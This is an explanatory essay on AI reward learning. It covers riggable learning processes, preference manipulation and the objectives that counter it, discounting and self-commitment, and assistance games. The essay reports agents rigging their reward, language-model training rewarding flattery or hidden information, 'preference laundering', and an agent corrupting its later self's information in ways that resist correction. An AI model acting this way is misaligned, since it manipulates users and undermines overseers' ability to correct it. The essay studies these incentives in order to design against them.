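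P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) P(μ|h), summed over the possible environments

A process is *unriggable* if the agent expects to end up with the same average reward function whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be influenceable.

One example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer he gets from the first parent he asks. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

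| What the child expects | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will say the same thing, but he doesn't know what | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | It can change the answer but not the odds |
| His mother will say banker and his father doctor | Riggable | It decides his career |

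In the riggable case, suppose that asking his mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. He still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 he would get by asking his father. Yet asking her is worse by both reward functions, since it lowers the banker's reward from 10 to 9 and the doctor's from 1 to 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a plan that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, they can relabel the reward functions so that the best policy chooses such a plan.

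An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gains by losing. The goal still has a 50% chance of being a win for White, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. According to *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, processes like this also generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. For example, if the child with two unpredictable parents overhears that his mother will say "banker", he can make that career more likely by asking her.

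One way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent. Suppose the agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. It can write the message itself. If the instruction instead refers to what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, a forged message is no evidence of the right reward.

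Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent could ask a parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step. They treated the mother's answer as correct, so the counterfactual agent learned what she would have said.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
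| Both doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The experiment shows that simple learning agents do develop these habits. But it makes the remedy look easier than it is, because the designers knew the mother was right and could specify exactly what counted as asking her.

An uninfluenceable learning process isn't necessarily good, either. *Reward function learning* points out that an agent could reliably learn what an adult wants and do the opposite, or follow the random answers of an infant. Learning from people's feedback is usually riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. A comment on the essay explains why this is hard to avoid. When an AI asks someone about her preferences, the AI learns about them, she learns about them herself, and she forms new ones. Forming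 new preferences is often necessary because existing ones are too vague, but it also gives the AI an opportunity to manipulate her.

### What Dewey's formula leaves to the designer

As Hibbard notes, the whole formula of Dewey's value learner amounts to a single fixed utility function over histories:

U*(h) = Σ P(U|h) U(h)

An agent that maximises U* has no reason to resist learning, because its updates are already part of the goal. Whether it has a reason to steer the learning depends on how the designer defines P(U|h).

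The household robot assigns probability 0.6 to a person wanting tea and 0.4 to her wanting coffee. Suppose it is better at making coffee, so satisfying a wish for coffee is worth 1 and a wish for tea 0.5. If asking carries no penalty, an open question is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The robot could instead ask a leading question to which she always replies "coffee". If the designer defined the right utility function as whatever the person says, the leading question is worth 1 and the robot asks it. If the designer used Bayes' theorem with an accurate model of how people answer, her reply carries no information. The probability that she wants coffee stays at 0.4, so the leading question is worth 0.4.

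This works as long as the question doesn't change what she wants. If it does, the designer has to specify whether P(U|h) refers to her wish before or after the question. The agent can no longer change her earlier wish, which is why Hibbard's choice of present values protects against manipulation. Each time the designer updates the moment whose values count, the agent gets another chance to influence the values it will serve.

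*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a test for an agent that updates its utility function from people's feedback. Suppose the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing the button would increase its expected utility, the design is faulty. To fix this, the essay proposes that the agent predict updates with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The agent would then plan with a model it may know to be false, though the essay notes that people reason about moral questions in a somewhat similar way.

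### Eight objectives for changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues study the choice between moments in general. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds the person's *cognitive state* θ to an ordinary decision process. This state includes anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function. The agent's action can change both the state of the world and θ:

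T(s′,θ′|s,θ,a)

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob would rather not see them, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. No policy is best by both of his reward functions, so the designer has to decide which should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Who evaluates each step | Main weakness |
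|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves her approving |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her first views, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have been without the AI | Gives up on improving her values, and can still change her |
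| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, if the AI leaves the course of her values unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, ignoring all later steps | Can still change her, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | A version of her that the designer chooses | Depends on that choice, and can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the AI could bring about | Often allows only inaction |

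With real-time reward, the AI loses 100 the first time it shows Bob a conspiracy theory, but gains 100 each time after that, so influencing him is worthwhile if the AI plans at least three steps ahead. With final reward, influencing him is worthwhile even if the AI plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider recommender systems that maximise clicks over time most similar to real-time reward. They compare the usual training of language models on human feedback to final reward, because people judge answers after reading them. Such training may reward flattery, or hiding information that would make the answer look worse.

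An AI that optimizes initial reward leaves Bob alone if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them, the AI keeps him believing them, and would influence him again if he changed his mind.

It can also push people away from the values it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that used his initial values would encourage him to become a poet, then keep him writing poetry while he rated every step at −10. Hibbard's rule has the same weakness if present people value a goal enough to approve of a future in which they pursue it unhappily. Using present people as the judges stops the agent from gaining merely by changing the judges, but doesn't stop it from changing people as a means to something else.

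Shortening the planning horizon is only a partial remedy. It rules out slow forms of influence and can make others not worth pursuing. But an AI that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it counts the immediate click and ignores the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", is their own attempt to allow good influence. A policy qualifies if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. The AI must then choose a qualifying policy for which no other is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

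The invented scores for helping, manipulating and educating show why this can be too cautious. Suppose doing nothing scores 0.4 by both present values and an educated person's values, and an educated person would give helping 0.6. Helping and educating then both qualify by these two sets of values. But ParetoUD also counts the values of the manipulated person whom the AI could create. If she scores doing nothing at 0.3, helping at 0.2 and educating at 0.1, her values rule out both plans. Present values rule out manipulation, so the AI's only option is to do nothing. Excluding the manipulated person's values would solve the problem, but the designer would then have to decide which values are legitimate, and ParetoUD was meant to avoid that decision.

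Carroll and colleagues also observe that the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective, because influencing Bob can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. Even knowing all of Bob's reward functions, and how each action changes them, would therefore not settle which one the AI should serve.

### Evidence that systems change their users

Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately simple and contain no human data, but Kanwal and Tran summarise several experiments on real platforms. In one, researchers altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw, and the emotions those users expressed shifted. In another, a randomly chosen group gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

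These experiments show that a platform can affect people's moods and political attitudes, but not that an AI discovered how to change what people want in order to raise its own score. A change in mood also need not involve a change in values. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait and flattery by language models as more direct signs of the incentives they describe.

Personal assistants may influence a user's preferences more than a shared news feed does. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve her wishes. Such a system could do well in any test that measured only whether its current users were satisfied.

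Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably affect preferences, and propose limits on how they do so. The AI would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being under several constraints. One limits conflict between her immediate wants, goals and deeper values. Another, *reflective endorsement*, limits how much she may regret the course of events when she looks back at the end.

In the invented example, manipulation would pass the endorsement test, since the people it has changed score it at 1.0. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit how far an AI may shift people's preferences or beliefs. But education shifts them too, so a limit on the size of the change could exclude both plans or neither. A designer would need to distinguish the two kinds of change, for instance by whether the AI gave people true information. Kanwal and Tran describe their framework as a starting point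 and have not tested it.

### Present, later or idealised values

The best argument for serving present values is that the people who hold them can still refuse something that would change them. Hibbard compares his agent to a man with a syringe who imagines life as an addict. The man sees that he would neglect his health, family, friends and work, so he doesn't take the drug. It would be strange to overrule him just because he would be glad of the drug once addicted. Present values are also the only ones of the three that are already fixed when the agent begins to plan.

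The case for serving a person's later values is strong when the person changed for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's first preferences. If the patient at first approved of unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot might keep encouraging them even if he would soon have come to question them. The later self also has to live with the results and may know more about them. This argument is much weaker if the agent caused the change to win approval.

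A designer could instead use *idealised values*, meaning what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for humanity as a whole, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. Carroll and colleagues classify it as a privileged reward, along with methods that correct for people's biases. In the invented example, idealised people might prefer education and reject manipulation, as most readers probably would.

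Nobody can observe an idealised person's behaviour, so the agent has to predict her choices from those of real people, and the designer has to specify which changes count as improvements. Two designers with the same data could disagree about whether a better-informed Alice would stick to her diet or stop worrying about it. Even if they agreed, an agent that served her idealised values might make the real Alice miserable, as the agent that served Derek's ambition made him miserable.

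Until there is a better way to tell education from manipulation, present values seem the safest default for an agent that can strongly influence people. The designer can reduce the drawbacks of this default by letting people approve particular changes in advance, such as a course of study or therapy, and by updating the judging moment at times the agent does not control. Neither measure settles what Alice's assistant should do about the fast food, because she approved the diet in advance and now wants to withdraw that approval.

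## Choosing how the agent discounts and acts on what it learned

Once an agent has learned what a person values and how she discounts, it still needs its own discount function, which the designer can copy from hers but does not have to. The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions when the data fit many different reward functions, as they usually do.

### Four ways to discount a gym membership

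Suppose an assistant manages the diary of the person who is thinking of joining a gym. It can buy the membership and then keep or cancel her training session. It knows her rewards (−1 for buying, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit) and her discount function, 1/(1 + t).

| Assistant's discount | Value of buying and exercising on the first day | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Hers, with a new plan at every step | 1 | Buys, then cancels the session |
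| Hers, with the weights fixed on the first day | 1 | Buys and keeps the session |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | −1.5 | Never buys |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | Buys and keeps the session |
| None, over three steps | 13 | Buys and keeps the session |

An assistant that copies her discount and replans at every step repeats her naïve mistake or, if it foresees the cancellation, never buys the membership. Either way, she misses the outcome she would have chosen on the first day. But an assistant that copies her discount needs less evidence about what she values than one that uses a different discount, because Skalse and Abate proved that a person's behaviour can leave her rewards too ambiguous for planning under a discount other than her own.

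Fixing her weights as of one date makes the plan consistent, but the plan then depends on which date is used. If she buys the membership herself and turns on the assistant the next day, the assistant measures delay from that day, values the session at −16 + 30/2 = −1, and cancels it.

With an exponential discount, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16γ + 30γ², which is positive when γ exceeds about 0.59. A designer who wanted to stay close to the person's impatience might choose γ to match her weight on the next step (γ = 0.5) or her weight two steps ahead (γ = 0.577). Both values are too low, so the assistant would never buy the membership, although she wants it on the first day.

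An agent that doesn't discount needs a finite horizon that is long enough to include the benefit. Over two steps, the assistant would count only the fee and the effort, a total of −17. For an assistant that serves one person, the natural horizon is the rest of her life. Nobody knows how long that is, but the designer can multiply each future reward by the probability that she will be alive to enjoy it. The assistant's own lifespan should make no difference, so even if she plans to replace it next year, it should take into account what happens to her afterwards.

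The choice of discount rate matters more over longer delays. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of 100 in 50 years is worth 100/1.03⁵⁰, or about 23, today, compared with 100 if there is no discount. An agent that discounts at 3% would refuse to give up 30 today to secure the benefit, while an agent that doesn't discount would give up 99.

### Is impatience a mistake?

*Pure time preference* means caring less about something merely because it comes later, not because it is less certain. Henry Sidgwick argued in 1874 that timing alone gives a person no reason to care more about one moment than another. Arthur Pigou (1920) compared impatience to faulty eyesight that makes distant pleasures look small. Frank Ramsey (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. If they are right, the agent should correct a person's impatience and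 discount only for risk. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change did roughly this, using a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. At that rate, a benefit of 100 in 50 years is worth about 95 today.

Followers of David Hume reply that preferences cannot be true or false. An assistant can tell a person what will happen next year, but on this view no fact settles how much she ought to care about it. Derek Parfit defended discounting more specifically, arguing that a person may reasonably care less about her later self as her links to it, such as memories, intentions and character, weaken over the years. This would justify a discount that depends on how much she changes, which may differ greatly from a fixed yearly rate. Parfit also saw that the argument can count against imprudence, because if her later self is almost a different person,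 harming that self is more like harming somebody else.

None of this supports discounting benefits to other people. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today would count for as much as 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. A designer may therefore have reason to adopt a person's discount rate for effects on that person's own life, but not for effects on people not yet born.

Refusing to discount can require enormous sacrifices from people living now, as the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999. An assistant that gave full weight to each of a person's remaining 10,000 days would have her give up 9,000 units of reward today to gain 1 unit a day from then on.

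In their work on present bias, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) judged people's choices by their *long-run* preferences, which keep the ordinary discount factor δ of the quasi-hyperbolic function but set the present-bias factor b to 1. Suppose the gym-goer has b = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. On the first day, buying the membership and exercising is worth 4.9 to her, but once she has the membership, exercising is worth −1.75 and she goes home. With b set to 1, the whole plan is worth 10.9, so by this criterion, exercising is the better choice. The argument for the criterion is that b matters only when the effort is due, and on every earlier day she would have agreed with the long-run ranking.

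Critics ask why choices made on earlier days should take priority. People who plan a workout a week ahead may underestimate how unpleasant it will be, so their choice on the day would be better informed. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a more cautious criterion, which ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. The gym-goer chooses exercise in advance but going home on the day, so the criterion doesn't rank the two, and an assistant can't use it to choose between them. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) objected to the idea of subtracting errors to reach a person's real preferences. They saw no psychological evidence that people have a consistent "inner rational agent".

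A true hyperbolic discounter has no single factor b for the long-run criterion to remove. When two successive rewards are n and n + 1 steps away, the ratio of her weight on the later reward to her weight on the earlier one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1 as n grows. From far enough ahead, she ranks plans as if she didn't discount at all. Taken literally, the criterion would have an assistant treat her as perfectly patient, which does much more than correct for temptation.

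Some of the disagreement disappears if part of the impatience is miscalculation, as Enke and colleagues found using choices that involved no waiting. An assistant can do the arithmetic for a person without judging how much she should care about the future. For the remaining impatience, a cautious default is to keep her δ and override her present bias only where she has asked for help sticking to a plan. The assistant then relies on her judgement about her impatience rather than the designer's.

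### Why an inconsistent agent would bind itself

Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that expects to become short-sighted for a while may gain by giving up some reward beforehand to commit itself to a policy. An assistant that has copied the gym-goer's discount is in this position on the first day. It values buying and exercising at 1, but it can foresee it would cancel the session.

A fine of slightly more than 1 for cancelling would solve the problem, because keeping the session, at −1, would then be better than cancelling. The fine would cost nothing because the assistant would never pay it. A refundable deposit is less effective. It would have to exceed 2, because on the day of the session the refund is still one step away and counts only half. Paying 2 on the first day and getting it back two steps later reduces the plan's value by 2 − 2/3 = 1.33, which is more than the plan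 is worth.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) analyses several such *commitment devices*, including removing an option, adding a new route and raising the reward at the end of a task. In one example, a slightly larger final reward leads the agent to complete the last step. Because the agent knows it will do this, it also completes the step before, and so on back to the beginning. The agent would therefore give up a lot at the start for a small increase in the final reward.

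A software agent may also be able to rewrite its own discount function. On the first day, the gym assistant gives the next two days weights of 1/2 and 1/3, and it prefers that its later self keep those weights. If it writes them into its program, they stay fixed as they were on the first day. A designer who chose replanning could therefore end up with a fixed plan, set when the agent became able to modify itself.

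An agent that discounts exponentially and judges every change by its current utility function has no motive to modify itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that an agent that doesn't know it can modify itself may do so by accident, and that one that maximises whatever its utility function returns at each moment has an incentive to change the function. With inconsistent discounting, an agent that judges the future by its current preferences does have a motive to modify itself, because it can foresee that its later self would depart from those preferences.

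The agent might still leave its utility function alone for some time. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) suggests that it could limit its later self's choices in other ways, or cut off or corrupt some of the information that self receives. The gym assistant could, for example, delete the cancellation form. This works badly if the later self will face more situations than the earlier one can plan for. If the person injured her knee after buying the membership, the assistant could no longer cancel the session. The same measures would make the agent harder for people to correct, which is a strong reason to give it a consistent discount from the start.

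### Averaging over the possible rewards

Even with a consistent discount, the agent rarely knows the reward function exactly. Take the person who could stop for a reward of 2 or continue and collect a reward L one step later. She gives L a weight of 1/2. Her behaviour shows that continuing is worth 1.5 to her in total, but not how much of this comes from L. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 values continuing at 1.5 + 0.4L, so it should continue only if L is above 1.25.

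If the designer assumes that L is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, continuing is worth 3.5 on average, so an agent that maximises average value continues. An agent that minimises its largest possible loss also continues, because continuing can lose at most 0.5 compared with the better option, while stopping can lose 3.5. If the designer allows L to range from −10 to 10, continuing is worth only 1.5 on average and can lose as much as 4.5, so the agent now stops under both rules. The person's behaviour is identical in the two cases, so the change in the agent's choice comes from the designer's assumption about the range.

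Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, looked for a neutral way to average over reward functions. The policy with the highest average return is the best policy for the average reward, because returns are weighted sums of rewards. They proved that giving equal probability to every reward function with values between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any data. They therefore limited the size of the values and advantages that a reward function implies, instead of the rewards themselves. Every policy is then equally likely, and the average reward has a simple formula. For a person who follows the softmax rule, it is log P(a|s), up to a change of scale.

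This is the function that leaves a person no reason to plan ahead. For the naïve gym-goer at β = 1, it assigns −0.31 each to buying a membership and to going home afterwards, and −1.31 each to exercising and to going straight home. Buying and then going home has the highest total, at −0.63, compared with −1.31 for going straight home and −1.63 for buying and then exercising. An assistant that planned with these numbers would therefore repeat her mistake. Lazzati and Metelli found something similar in simulations on a grid of 100 squares. When the new environment reversed the direction of every move, the plans closely resembled attempts to replay the expert's original actions. With no information beyond behaviour, averaging amounts to a form of imitation.

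### Guarding against the worst case

The alternative is to limit the damage that any of the possible rewards could reveal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out a general method:

1. Turn each piece of evidence into a constraint. If a person prefers one clip of behaviour to another, this excludes every reward function under which the other clip has the higher return.
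2. Keep the reward functions that satisfy all the constraints.
3. For each decision the agent could make, find the largest loss under any of these reward functions.
4. Make the decision for which this largest loss is smallest.

The designer can also use the method to find out how large the loss might be. If the possible loss is too large, the evidence is not enough for the task, and the designer has to collect more or accept a weaker guarantee.

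Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates only how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return, m and M, that are compatible with the evidence. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. When the algorithm has to estimate policies and transition probabilities from samples, its error exceeds this bound by at most any chosen margin ε, with high probability. Halving ε takes about four times as many samples. The proof requires at least one reward function that satisfies every constraint with some slack.

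In the experiment, a simulated person called Alice travels along a three-lane road and values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value was 0.39. Six pieces of evidence about her preferences were consistent with values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward function from the same set could have been off by as much as 1.64.

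A midpoint always halves the largest possible error, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. The range also includes zero, so the evidence did not establish which policy Alice prefers. The algorithm's main benefit here is that it shows this uncertainty, which a method that picked one reward function would have hidden. Rob-ReL does not find a policy for an agent to follow. Planning against the worst case is usually hard to compute and can make an agent very cautious.

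### Assistance games

An agent can also find out more before it acts, as the household robot did when it asked about tea and coffee. In the example of stopping or continuing, suppose L is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Without asking, the agent continues and gets 2.3 on average. Knowing L would raise the average to 2.35, so the agent should give up at most 0.05 in reward to learn it. If L is equally likely to be −10 or 10, knowing it raises the average from 2 to 3.75, so the agent should give up at most 1.75. A question is worth asking when the possible rewards favour different actions and the wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

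*Assistance games* build this reasoning into the agent's objective. Alan Fern and colleagues (2014) and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced them, the latter as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the assistant's. Only the person knows θ, which describes her goal. The assistant maximises the expected discounted total of this reward, given what it has inferred about θ from her actions so far. It asks, waits or takes a reversible step whenever doing so has a higher expected total than acting on its best guess. If the model of the person's behaviour is fixed, the assistant faces a planning problem in which θ is the only hidden variable.

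*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the idea to language-model assistants. It subtracts a penalty for each question the user reads, each answer she writes and each wrong action the assistant takes. It also tests the assistant on simulated users who differ from its internal model of them, just as real users would.

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games with at most about twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint and the assistant does not. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one. In early tests, an assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built at most 7% of the house, because it had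 to learn both to guess the goal and to act on that guess from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero separates these tasks. One part of its neural network predicts the goal, another predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to plan.

| | Simulated person's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness to real people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
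| No assistant | 245 | – | – |
| Assistant trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They noticed that it learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others. An assistant can therefore be useful while still uncertain which of a very large set of goals its user has. However, the goals were all houses from one collection, and training used the correct blueprint for each. Nobody has a comparable collection of complete human utility functions to train an assistant on.

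*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a smaller building task to show how much the robot's model of the person matters. Two blocks remain, and the person places one before the robot places the other. She wants either both blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants both at the side, and the robot initially gives this goal a probability of 0.2. She places her block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as if she were alone, so it expects someone with the other goal to make the same move half the time. The probability it gives her actual goal rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3, and it puts the last block on top. Whenever the initial probability is below 1/3, no move she makes will get her the structure she wants from this robot.

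A robot does better if it treats the person's action as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted a block on top could have put it there and removed all doubt, so when the block is at the side, the robot infers that the person has the other goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning reaches the best possible result in one round when each goal has its own signal and signalling leaves the person no worse off.

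The advantage of the robot that looks for signals depends on whether the person signals. If she does, it always completes the right structure. If she ignores the robot and chooses between equally good moves at random, it completes the right structure in 60% of cases, against 80% for the ordinary robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise that the robot that looks for signals leaves her in control, since she can get either structure once she knows how it interprets her moves.

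Preferences can also change while the assistant is learning. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which the person may have a different goal in every round. The assistant sees the person's action and, afterwards, the shared reward. They give efficient algorithms for both players whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Halving the average shortfall from the 63% level takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players share a code in advance. The guarantee holds only if the assistant's actions do not influence what the person wants.

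*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. A designer could partly answer this by letting θ include her biases and discount function as well as her goals. But the usual definition makes both players share one discount factor γ, which cannot represent the gym-goer's change of mind. If she buys the membership and then tells the assistant to cancel the session, the designer must already have decided whether that instruction corrects the assistant's estimate of θ or is the lapse the assistant was supposed to prevent.
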